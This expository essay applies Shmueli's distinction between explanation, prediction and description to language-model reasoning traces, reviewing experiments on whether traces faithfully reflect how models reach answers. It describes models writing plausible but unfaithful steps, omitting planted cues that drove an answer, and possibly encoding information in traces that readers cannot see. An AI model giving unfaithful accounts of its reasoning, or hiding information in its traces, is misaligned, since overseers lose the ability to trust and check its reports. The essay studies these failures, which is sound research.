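# Is a language model's chain of thought an explanation of its answer or a description that goes with it? Shmueli's distinction applied to reasoning traces

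## Description, prediction and explanation in statistics

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and tells the model to think step by step. The model writes six steps. They state that the perimeter is the sum of the three sides and that the question doesn't give the hypotenuse. By the Pythagorean theorem, the square of the hypotenuse is 25 + 144 = 169, so its length is 13 cm, and the sum of the sides is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. The model then answers 30 cm.

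Every line is true, each follows from the lines before it, and the last one agrees with the answer. This shows that the answer is right and that a reader who worked through the same steps would reach it, but not how the network reached it. The network may have needed to write down 169 before it could produce 13. But the sides 5, 12 and 13 make one of the most familiar right triangles in school mathematics, so the network may have memorised the third side, or even the perimeter, during training. Barez and colleagues list memorised patterns of this kind among the ways a model can bypass the steps it writes out. If that happened here, the six lines would read exactly the same and still describe the triangle correctly, but they would be a wrong account of how the network reached its answer.

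A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text, and it writes one word at a time. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for general readers by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model learns its own strategies during training instead of being directly programmed with them. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, and the model's developers cannot simply read them. The trace, by contrast, is ordinary text. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that the model writes it into a scratchpad as part of its response, and a program then routes it into a separate stream.

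The researchers who popularised the method defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps that lead to the final output", but cautioned that they could not say whether the network was actually reasoning (both quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, 2026). At first, users got such text by asking for it. Reasoning models produce it without being asked. OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models* describes models that use "internal reasoning tokens before producing a response", where tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Developers often begin by training a model to imitate worked solutions, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) recounts, and then reward it when a program can verify its steps or its final answer. The program checks whether the text is correct, but does not compare it with the computation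 inside the network.

Statisticians have long faced a similar problem. An equation can fit a set of data closely, and it may still be unclear what researchers can claim from the fit. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sorted the possible claims by the researcher's purpose in building the equation. She was writing about regressions and forecasting algorithms. She did not discuss language models, though she listed natural language processing among the fields that care mostly about prediction. Others have begun to apply her distinction to language models. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites her in arguing that a model that predicts what people will choose, and supplies a believable rationale, has not thereby explained why they chose it. Wang's subject is human decisions, however, whereas the triangle trace is supposed to account for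 the model's own answer.

### Three purposes

A statistical model is an equation with some unknown numbers, which the analyst estimates from data. Shmueli defines explanatory modelling as using such models to test whether data support a theory of what causes what. Predictive modelling means applying a statistical model or a data-mining algorithm to data to predict new or future observations. Any method that produces predictions qualifies, however opaque. Descriptive modelling aims to summarise the structure of the data compactly, not to predict, and it uses causal theory informally or not at all.

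Shmueli speaks of modelling instead of models because the purpose affects the whole process, from the design of the study to what the researcher reports. A reader may not be able to tell from the finished equation alone which purpose it served.

The philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim equated explanation with prediction in an influential 1948 paper, and Shmueli traces the later confusion between the two back to them. By 1959 Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher were arguing that the uncertainty in an explanation differs in kind from the uncertainty in a forecast. Philosophers continued the debate for decades. Statisticians took it up mainly when they discussed how to choose between competing models, and Shmueli wrote her article because she could find no treatment of the rest of the modeling process.

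### Constructs and measurements

Shmueli argues that explanation and prediction differ because measurable data do not accurately represent the things that theories are about. She calls these things constructs, and they include trust, poverty, anger and well-being. One of her examples is a 2003 study of online shopping by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, who hypothesised that people are more likely to use a website if they perceive it as useful or easy to use. Perceived usefulness cannot be measured directly. Researchers in such fields typically ask people questions, score the answers, and argue from theory and earlier studies that the score can stand in for the construct. This step is called operationalisation.

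Her formal picture keeps the two levels apart. A theory holds that a construct 𝒳 causes a construct 𝒴 by way of some function ℱ:

𝒴 = ℱ(𝒳)

The analyst has neither 𝒳 nor 𝒴. She has measured variables X and Y, and to these she fits a function f, which gives the expected (that is, average) value of Y for each value of X:

E(Y) = f(X)

The theoretical function ℱ may be a diagram of arrows, a supply-and-demand plot or a set of sentences. It rarely has enough detail to determine a single f, so analysts often try several.

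A researcher who wants to explain is trying to learn ℱ, so she uses the data to estimate an f that is as close to ℱ as possible. A forecaster sets aside the constructs and ℱ, and uses f to predict new values of Y. A researcher who wants to describe also works only with the measurements, and asks only what pattern connects them.

An explanatory f represents a causal function, so the researcher constructs it from the theory and uses it to test existing hypotheses. A predictive f captures an association. The forecaster often lets the data determine its shape and judges it on cases that were not available when he built it. Bias is the error from writing down the wrong equation, and variance is the error from estimating an equation on a limited sample. An explanatory modeller mainly tries to remove bias. A forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias if doing so reduces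 variance by more, which is why a less true model can sometimes predict better than a true one.

### One equation, used three ways

An equation for coin prices shows how little of this is visible in the algebra. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues, in a 2007 study that Shmueli discusses at length, used 461 coin auctions on eBay to work out what determines the final price. They fitted four regressions, one of which was

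log(Price) = β₀ + β₁ log(BookValue) + β₂ log(MinBid) + β₃ Reserve + β₄ NumDays + β₅ PosRating + β₆ NegRating + ε

BookValue is the standard valuation of the coin, MinBid is the opening bid, and Reserve records whether the seller set a secret minimum price. NumDays is the length of the auction in days. The two ratings are counts of positive and negative feedback about the seller, and ε is the part of the log price that the other terms don't account for. The analyst estimates each β. For example, β₄ is the change in the logarithm of the price associated with one more day, when the other variables stay the same.

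Lucking-Reiley and colleagues wanted to explain prices. To read β₄ as the effect of an extra day, they had to suppose that no cause missing from the equation influenced both the length of an auction and its price. They saw a gap here themselves: an attractive listing may raise the price, and they had no means of judging photographs and written descriptions. Suppose that sellers with better photographs also tended to choose longer auctions. β₄ would then come out positive even if the additional days did nothing, because the quality of the listing would be a common cause of both. (In another of Shmueli's examples, a person's true state of health stands in this position between health insurance and visits to the doctor.)

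Causal reasoning also determined which variables went into the equation. The number of bidders very likely affects the price, but the researchers left it out because it depends on choices that bidders make during the auction. They kept variables with statistically insignificant coefficients because those variables belonged to the theory. They used the four versions of the regression to test whether the effect of auction length held up when they measured length differently. They stated the result in causal terms, writing that a seller's choice of a longer auction "significantly increases the auction price on average".

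The same equation can serve as a description. In a later talk, *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?*, Shmueli sets out a regression for each of the three purposes and lists what the analyst must check. If the purpose is descriptive, β₄ shows that longer auctions went with higher prices among listings that were alike on the other variables. This would be true even if better photographs were the whole reason. The analyst treats the variables as observables that stand for nothing further, keeps those that are statistically significant, and examines the residuals, the gaps between the actual and fitted prices, to judge the fit. The risk is multicollinearity, where two variables move together so closely that the analyst cannot separate their coefficients.

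A seller who wants to predict what her own coin will fetch needs the left-hand side of the equation for a future auction and has little use for the βs. The analyst sets aside some of the auctions, fits the equation to the rest, and measures the prediction error on those he set aside. He keeps a variable if it reduces that error. A much larger error on the held-out auctions than on the fitted ones is a sign of overfitting, which means the equation fits chance patterns in the sample that will not recur. Unrecorded photographs matter less for prediction. If good photographs and long auctions continue to occur together, NumDays will still improve the forecast, whatever the reason.

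This version also omits the number of bidders, but for a practical reason, since nobody knows it until the auction closes. A forecaster predicting halfway through can count the bids so far, and Shmueli, who has worked on such forecasts, reports that the count is useful.

β₄ could therefore be a misleading estimate of what an extra day does to the price while it remains an accurate summary of the sample and a useful ingredient in a forecast. None of the descriptive or predictive checks would have exposed the problem, because neither asks what would happen if a seller changed the length of an auction and nothing else.

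### Where the causal claim comes from

An experiment could test exactly that. Yet Shmueli conjectures that social scientists usually test causal hypotheses by fitting association-based models, such as regressions, to observational data, which come from situations the researcher did not control. She bases this on her collaborations, some of the literature and conversations with researchers in a range of fields. She acknowledges that better-suited methods exist, including designed experiments and specialised techniques of causal inference, but writes that researchers justify doing without them on the ground that "the theory itself provides the causality".

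Shmueli takes the practice as given more than she endorses it, and she shapes her definition to fit it. She defines explanatory modelling as what these fields do when they test a causal theory. This definition is broad enough that a study can count as explanatory modelling and still get the causes wrong, if its theory is wrong.

Shmueli is just as generous with the term explanatory power, which she uses for the strength of the relationship that the fitted model indicates. Researchers usually report it with statistics such as R², the share of the variation in Y that the fitted equation accounts for, as the coin study did for each of its regressions. But R² is the same whether or not a theory supports the equation. Without a causal theory, it measures association rather than causation, as Shmueli notes of predictive models. Interpreting it causally requires a separate argument that the measurements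 track the constructs and that no common cause has been left out. If that argument fails, the model is only a description, even though its R² is unchanged.

Explanations are also harder to check than predictions. As Shmueli remarks in a footnote, anyone can observe whether a predictive model predicts accurately. An explanatory model can never be confirmed, and it is harder to contradict.

### Separate kinds of power

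Shmueli's 2010 article is mainly about explaining versus predicting. It covers description only in one short subsection, included partly to prevent confusion with the other two, and in a later footnote. Shmueli observes that statisticians develop descriptive models more than any other kind, but she focuses on researchers in other disciplines, who do not commonly use such models to build or test theories.

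Shmueli contrasts explaining with predicting for most of the article, but she warns against treating them as opposite ends of a scale. They are two dimensions, and a model has some amount of each. A footnote adds that description can be a third dimension with its own criteria. Navigators kept using the predictions of Ptolemaic astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre of the heavens, long after astronomers had proved the theory wrong. Shmueli's example of the reverse case is Darwinian evolution, which she says advanced science although nobody can test its predictive accuracy. Many biologists would dispute the example, but such a theory is possible.

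The Netflix Prize is a better-documented case. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its predictions of customers' film ratings by at least 10 per cent. A team from AT&T, which later formed part of the winning group, tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. The team believed that these facts could explain some of the viewers' behaviour, but adding them did not improve the accuracy of a well-tuned model based on ratings alone.

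Researchers often conflate explanation with prediction. Shmueli quotes an ecology article on forest beetles whose authors set out to study predictive power and calculated R². She and Otto Koppius also searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information-systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those used proper predictive modelling or testing.

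In her later talk, Shmueli treats description as equal to explanation and prediction, and defines a kind of power for each. Explanatory power is the strength of the relationship in the model, predictive power is accuracy on new observations, and descriptive power is a good fit that generalises to the population. The best model for one purpose need not be the best for another. She says of the three kinds of power that researchers "cannot infer one from the others".

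Shmueli nevertheless expects an explanatory model to show at least some predictive accuracy, and writes that testing its predictions provides a "reality check" on the theory behind it. She wants researchers to report both explanatory power and predictive accuracy because very poor predictions cast doubt on a theory. Accurate predictions support a theory but don't prove it, since a wrong theory, like Ptolemy's, can also make them.

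Description and prediction can differ just as clearly, and the talk illustrates this with election polls. Most polls aim to measure current public opinion, whereas a forecast has to estimate what opinion will be on election day. If opinion shifts in between, a poll that accurately described the week it was taken may be useless as a forecast.

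## What would make a reasoning trace an explanation of the answer

Applying Shmueli's distinction to traces takes a further argument, which is not hers, and the argument starts by matching up the parts.

The question corresponds to Shmueli's cause 𝒳, and the model's answer corresponds to her effect 𝒴. The function ℱ is then whatever process in the network led from "5 cm and 12 cm" to "30 cm". The trace is a candidate account of that process, so it corresponds to the fitted equation f.

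A trace can serve as a description, an aid to prediction or an explanation, just as the coin equation could. As a description, the six lines about the triangle lay out a valid route from the question to the answer. As an aid to prediction, they might help someone guess what the model will answer when the legs are 9 and 12. As an explanation, they have to match ℱ, which means the network must have reached 30 by way of 169 and 13, or at least by a process that the lines describe correctly.

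Reasoning is a construct in Shmueli's sense, and the reader has only text in its place. Nobody knew ℱ in the coin study, whereas anyone who runs a language model on their own machine can record every number the network computes. ℱ is then available in complete detail but still unreadable. People lack an account that is both short enough to follow and true of those numbers, and a trace looks like one.

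Nothing in a reasoning trace shows that it explains the answer. Shmueli's social scientists get the causal reading of an equation from their theory, and readers of a trace do much the same. They see a series of steps and an answer that follows from them, and they supply the theory that the steps led to the answer. Researchers do this too. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by their claims about the traces. In 217 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation.

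Causes in the subject matter are also easy to confuse with causes in the model. A trace can correctly describe why a pavement is slippery and still be wrong about how the network reached its answer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, use the example of a pavement that may be slippery because of rain or a sprinkler, and assume that traces work because they reflect real causal relations of this kind. To measure the "average causal effect" of one step on another, they ask a language model to score the impact out of 100. That score is the model's opinion about the text, and obtaining it doesn't require changing a step and observing what happens to the answer.

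### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of model explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

They argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer doesn't help either, because models make mistakes, and a faithful account of a mistake has to include whatever went wrong.

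An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking highlight indicates a correct output. But the highlights have nothing to do with which words mattered to the model, so in Shmueli's terms they have predictive value but no explanatory value.

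Language models tend to produce plausible explanations by default, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024). Developers train the models on human writing, then on the preferences of human raters, who reward answers that seem coherent. Raters see only the text, so this training favours convincing explanations whether or not they are faithful.

Faithfulness is much harder to measure. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Some researchers also change the definition. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This makes faithfulness a form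 of predictive power, but a wrong account can also predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did.

### What a causal account has to get right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, applied this idea to explanation. An intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value and lets the rest respond. On this view, explaining an outcome means identifying what would have changed it. By this standard, β₄ explains coin prices only if an extra day would itself change them.

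Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes Michael Strevens's theory, in which an explanation includes only the factors that made a difference. Physics can describe in great detail how a window shattered, but an explanation of why it shattered at all can leave out most of that detail. Philosophers who study mechanisms usually want more detail. They note that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing the steps that lead to it.

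Researchers have similar disagreements about traces. Barez and colleagues expect a trace to include every causally important factor and to describe correctly how those factors relate, but not to list every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is more lenient. It argues that a trace compresses the model's reasoning, so one that omits an influential factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected this kind of difficulty because every summary loses information. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

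The difference-making view suggests that a trace can omit details as long as the omission doesn't mislead a reader about what could have changed the answer. If the triangle trace leaves out how the network added 12 and 13, the reader loses little. But if the network recalled the perimeter of a familiar triangle instead of calculating it, the reader would wrongly expect an error in the squaring step to change the answer.

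### Two meanings of "faithful"

An experimenter who studies a trace can intervene on two different things. She can change the text of the trace, or she can change something that the text is about, such as the length of a side. Researchers have used "faithful" in connection with both. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish "causal" faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the trace, from "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation reflect how the model made its decision. (Strictly, their causal kind is the explanatory kind with dependence added, but they recommend measuring dependence separately.)

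A reasoning trace could explain an answer in two senses, causal dependence and accurate report. The answer causally depends on the trace if changing the trace's content changes the answer. A trace is an accurate report if it correctly states what made the difference to the answer, whether or not the trace itself affected it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) formalizes accurate report. For each concept in a question, researchers estimate how much the concept affected the answer and how strongly the model's explanations imply that it did. The more closely the two sets of estimates match, the more faithful the explanations.

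An answer can depend on a trace that is not an accurate report. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question. The model may copy 32 into its sixth step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the number came from. They present this as a failure of dependence, because the written steps are not the fundamental reason for the answer. But if someone changed the sixth step back to 30 and the model then answered 30 cm, the answer would depend on the trace, even though the trace would still omit the line that caused the error.

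In another of their examples, a trace gives the hypotenuse as 16 and later adds a hypotenuse of 13. The model has corrected an error without writing the correction down. The faulty step may still have helped the model reach the answer, as Barez and colleagues allow, but a reader who followed the steps literally would get a different answer. Siegel and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that a model comes to use words in ways people do not, so that its trace carries information readers cannot see. Deleting such a trace could make the model's answer wrong, even though readers could learn nothing from the trace's ordinary meaning about how the model found the answer.

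An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused the answer, but it can still be correct. Siegel and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, a sentence about three people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and asked whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. The model leaned towards "neutral", meaning maybe. When they inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the probability of "contradiction" rose from about 24 to 94 per cent. The model then wrote that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, which correctly identified the word that had changed its answer.

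Siegel and colleagues repeated this with many inserted words and calculated the correlation between how far a word shifted the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. On this task, the correlation was 0.41 when the explanation came after the answer and 0.30 when it came before. On another task, spotting the sentence that violates common sense, it was 0.17 when the explanation came after and 0.24 when it came before. Writing the explanation first therefore did not reliably make it more accurate. None of these correlations is close to 1, so the explanations were only partly accurate.

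A report might also be accurate for the wrong reason. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested 62 models and found that those that imitated human explanations were often about as faithful as those trained to follow instructions. They suggest that some problems have one natural solution, which a competent model will use and a model trained to sound human will describe, even if it is not recounting its own process. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore also asks whether the real cause of an answer influences the computation that produces the explanation, regardless of what the explanation mentions.

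### Four causal structures

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the possible connections between the instruction, the trace and the answer. The instruction is the wording of the prompt, including the task description and any accompanying remarks. The problem the model has to solve stays the same throughout.

In a causal chain, the instruction influences the trace, and the trace determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction influences both the trace and the answer, but the trace doesn't affect the answer. The trace and the answer can still agree, just as long auctions and high prices would go together if good photographs caused both. In a full connection, the answer depends on the trace and also directly on the instruction. In isolation, the answer depends on neither, perhaps because the model has memorised it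 or is guessing.

Bao and colleagues associate the causal chain with faithful traces. This is right if "faithful" means that the answer causally depends on the trace, but a causal chain does not guarantee that the trace accurately reports what influenced the answer. For example, a misleading remark in the prompt could lead the model to write a biased trace that never mentions the remark, and that trace could then determine the answer.

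An invented example shows why researchers cannot identify the structure from how often trace and answer agree. Two models answer the same yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and each writes a trace that ends in yes or no before it answers. One model copies. It gives the conclusion of its trace as its answer in 95 per cent of cases and the opposite in the other 5 per cent. The other model forms a hidden guess as soon as it reads the question. Its trace ends in that guess 97.5 per cent of the time, its answer matches the guess 97.5 per cent of the time, and the slips in one are independent of the slips in the other. The guessing model's trace and answer agree when both match the guess or when both depart from it:

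0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.951

With either model, therefore, a reader who predicts the answer from the trace's conclusion will be right about 95 per cent of the time. If yes and no are equally common among the answers, R² is also about 0.81 for both.

An experimenter can tell the two models apart by reversing the conclusion of every trace before the model answers, but not by reading the traces. The copying model follows the reversed conclusion in 95 per cent of cases. The guessing model answers as it would have anyway, so its answer matches the reversed conclusion in only about 5 per cent.

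*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a model that looks at a scene, writes a trace and decides where to go. The researchers replaced the trace but kept the image, instructions and network the same, and the decision followed the new trace. Comparing models trained with and without traces could not show whether the trace caused the decision, because the same training might have produced both. To check that the model was not just copying phrases such as "turn right", the researchers also altered traces it had written about the current scene, and the effect was nearly as large.

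### What the experiments found

Bao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which newer models have long since overtaken. The tasks were addition, multiplication, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K and three sets of logic questions. For each model and task they estimated an average treatment effect:

ATE = E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y)

Y is the answer, scored as right or wrong, and do(X) means that the experimenter sets X. Shmueli's forecaster, who uses E(Y) = f(X), only has to observe X.

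To test whether the trace affects the answer, they kept the instruction the same and replaced the trace with a correct one or one containing planted errors. To test whether the instruction has an effect of its own, they kept the trace the same and reworded the instruction or added a remark in favour of a wrong answer. They inferred a causal link if accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount.

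GPT-3.5 had different causal structures on different tasks. On GSM8K it answered 74 per cent of the problems correctly with its own traces, all of them when given correct traces and 2 per cent when given faulty ones. A remark in favour of a wrong answer made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues classified this as a causal chain. On addition, accuracy was 78 per cent with its own traces, 77 per cent with correct traces and 76 per cent with faulty ones, but the misleading remark reduced it to 23 per cent. They classified this as a common cause. The model still wrote out its additions digit by digit, and more than 60 per cent of its incorrect traces came with correct answers.

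In the common-cause cases, Bao and colleagues infer that the model already has a "latent belief" about the answer and writes the trace to explain it. This may be right, but they did not observe a belief. The common cause they manipulated was the instruction, and their results show that a remark in the prompt can change the answer without going through the trace. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is more cautious. It assumes that hidden factors, such as the training data and the model's tendencies, drive both the decision and the explanation, and it does not try to identify them all. Instead, the researchers add one known factor to the prompt and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor.

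In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to reasoning models. They tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each. The table shows how many model-task pairs each study assigned to each structure.

| Structure | Does the trace affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Bao and colleagues, 24 pairs | Fu and colleagues, 30 pairs with ordinary models | Fu and colleagues, 30 pairs with reasoning models |
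|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 | 8 | 1 |

The trace affected the answer in 28 of the 30 pairs with reasoning models and in 16 of the 30 with ordinary models. The type of training seems to matter. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, had a causal chain on five of their six tasks. Three smaller models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output had a causal chain on only three of six.

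The classification of any single pair is less certain than the totals. Of the 24 model-task pairs that the two studies share, seven were assigned a different structure in 2025 than in 2024. GPT-4 on GSM8K, for example, went from a causal chain to isolation. The later study used only harmful changes and dropped the test with correct traces, which may explain some of these differences. Statistical significance also depends on the number of questions. A misleading remark lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on a logic task with 204 questions, which was not significant, but a drop of 1.7 points on another logic task with 600 questions was significant. Both studies also measured only accuracy, so their test would detect no effect if a change to the prompt turned as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong.

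Reasoning models first write a long passage of thinking, then a shorter set of steps, and then the answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiplication stayed at 99 per cent when Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking and kept the steps, but fell to 65 per cent when they randomised the steps and kept the thinking. Randomising the thinking alone made no significant difference on any of DeepSeek-R1's six tasks. The thinking may still have affected the answer through the steps, because the model wrote them after reading its original thinking and could already have carried over anything useful. The experiment measured only the effect of the thinking that bypasses the steps.

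### Where the analogy strains

A reasoning trace is part of the system it describes, unlike an equation for coin prices, which has no effect on the auctions. The model reads the trace as it writes the answer, so the trace may be a cause of the answer as well as an account of it. "Faithful" therefore has two meanings for traces, whereas Shmueli needed only one kind of explanation for equations. An experimenter who edits a trace also changes the process under study, so she has to infer what happened in the original run by comparing it with the edited one.

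But traces are much easier to experiment on than auctions. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues could not rerun the same auction with the same bidders and make it one day longer. A researcher can give a model the same question repeatedly, remove the randomness from its choice of words, as Bao and colleagues did, and replace a single line of the trace. Someone with access to a language model therefore has less reason than a social scientist to rely on theory to establish causality.

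The analogy is weakest when the claim concerns a single answer. Shmueli's models describe populations, and β₄ is an average over many auctions. A person who asks why the model answered 30 cm usually wants to know about that answer. *Walk the Talk?* defines faithfulness for a single question and then averages over questions to score a dataset, but the average doesn't show whether a particular trace is faithful. Suppose that a third invented model copies its trace on half of the questions and follows a hidden guess on the other half. After the experimenter reverses the traces, about 50 per cent of the answers will match the reversed conclusions. That figure describes the model correctly, but it can't be used to tell which answers came from their traces. To test one answer, the experimenter has to reverse the trace for that question and see what the model answers. Even then, one of the model's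 occasional slips could mislead her.

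## What a trace's plausibility and predictive value show

Most people who read a trace cannot edit it and rerun the model, but they can judge whether it makes sense or use it to predict how the model will answer a similar question. In Shmueli's terms, the first treats the trace as a description and the second as an aid to prediction.

### What a good description achieves

A good trace, like the six lines about the triangle, shows steps from the question to the answer that a person can check. If a step is wrong, the reader can find it, which they couldn't do with only the answer.

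Barez and colleagues argue that plausible but unfaithful explanations encourage too much trust and can hide systematic errors. They report that some researchers consider such explanations good enough if they are useful. For example, a model might diagnose a patient by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but these researchers would accept it because it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis.

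Their reply is stronger for diagnoses than for perimeters. The six lines prove that the perimeter is 30 cm, however the network arrived at it. A textbook argument usually only makes a diagnosis likely, so the doctor also relies on the model's judgement. A model that copies from similar cases may misdiagnose a patient who resembles earlier patients only superficially, and the doctor would not be able to tell from the textbook argument.

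The 2025 version of Barez and colleagues' paper sets three requirements for a faithful trace. Its steps must be procedurally sound, meaning they follow the relevant standards of logic, probability or law. They must be causally relevant, so that replacing an assertion with its opposite would change the answer. They must also be complete, disclosing all the relevant causes. A reader can check soundness but needs experiments to check relevance and completeness. Soundness is also a strange requirement for a faithful account. As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, a faithful account of a mistake has to include whatever went wrong, so a trace that accurately recorded a fallacy would fail the soundness requirement.

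Many researchers nevertheless treat traces as a way to interpret models. The 2025 version estimated that 244 of 1,000 papers did so, and the 2026 version gives 217. The 244 included 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars.

A reader can confirm that a trace is sound and agrees with the answer without learning anything about the network. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a description of adding two numbers by the schoolbook method when its network had partly used a shortcut.

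### Right answers after irrelevant traces

Models often answer more accurately when they write a trace first. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the steps explains this improvement. They trained small language models from scratch to find a path from a start cell to a goal in mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path.

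The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken to reach it and estimated distance left. Each line records one operation, so a program can replay the trace and detect illegal operations, such as stepping into a wall, which is a stricter check than ordinary prose allows.

The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace of a different maze. On mazes of the kind used in training, a model trained without traces found a valid path 10 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained with correct traces and 83 per cent for one trained with swapped traces. For another pair of models, trained on mazes with loops, the figures were 56 per cent with correct traces and 89 per cent with swapped ones. The models trained with swapped traces never wrote a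 valid trace.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the traces more valid. On mazes with loops, it raised the correct-trace model's accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of the model's correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the proportion of swapped traces. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few and recovered when they swapped nearly all. They think this suggests that consistency matters more than correctness. They speculate that a trace works like an addition to the prompt, which can make a right answer more likely even if people can't make sense of it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on some tasks after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The filler may help simply by giving the network more computation before it answers.

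Training on irrelevant traces works less well on some tasks. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. Models trained on swapped traces still answered 82 per cent of problems correctly within the range of difficulty used in training. They solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations, which may not have required a trace at all, but only 20 per cent of those with fifteen. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, longer than any in training, they scored about 17 per cent, little better than always answering zero. A model trained on correct traces scored between 58 and 83 per cent on the same problems.

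When the researchers scrambled the training traces at a rate of 10 per cent, accuracy stayed about the same even on the longest problems, although none of the traces the model wrote passed the check. At a rate of 30 per cent, accuracy on problems with 20 operations fell from 83 to 44 per cent.

Anyone comparing a swapped trace with its problem would see that the trace was irrelevant. The model trained on correct traces made errors that are harder to notice. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of its correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic and broke no rules of form, but used the wrong quantities. Suppose a problem has 21 manatees in each marsh and 21 salivary glands in each manatee. A trace that adds the manatees where it should add the glands gets the right total, and a reader who checks only the sums will accept it.

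Features that look like planning can also come from the training data. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities that the question requires, and took this as evidence that the models plan ahead. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on valid traces that included unnecessary calculations, the models wrote unnecessary calculations too. They also asked a different question about the same problem, and found calculations in the trace that only the original question required.

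Other work suggests that the most useful traces for training a model may not be the ones people would choose. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written traces that end in wrong answers can improve reasoning more than training on correct traces written by people. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 125 people to rate several kinds of trace. The raters found DeepSeek-R1's traces the hardest to interpret, yet developers use them to improve smaller models.

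These experiments show that improved accuracy is poor evidence that a trace describes the model's reasoning. They don't show that a valid trace has no effect on the answer, and neither the maze nor the mathematics experiment tracked the computation inside the network. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that traces can have a meaning people understand, but deny that they must have one. Most of the models were small and trained on a single kind of puzzle, though Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they retrained Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model.

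### People's accounts of their own choices

People also give convincing but false accounts of why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments on such accounts. In one, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered.

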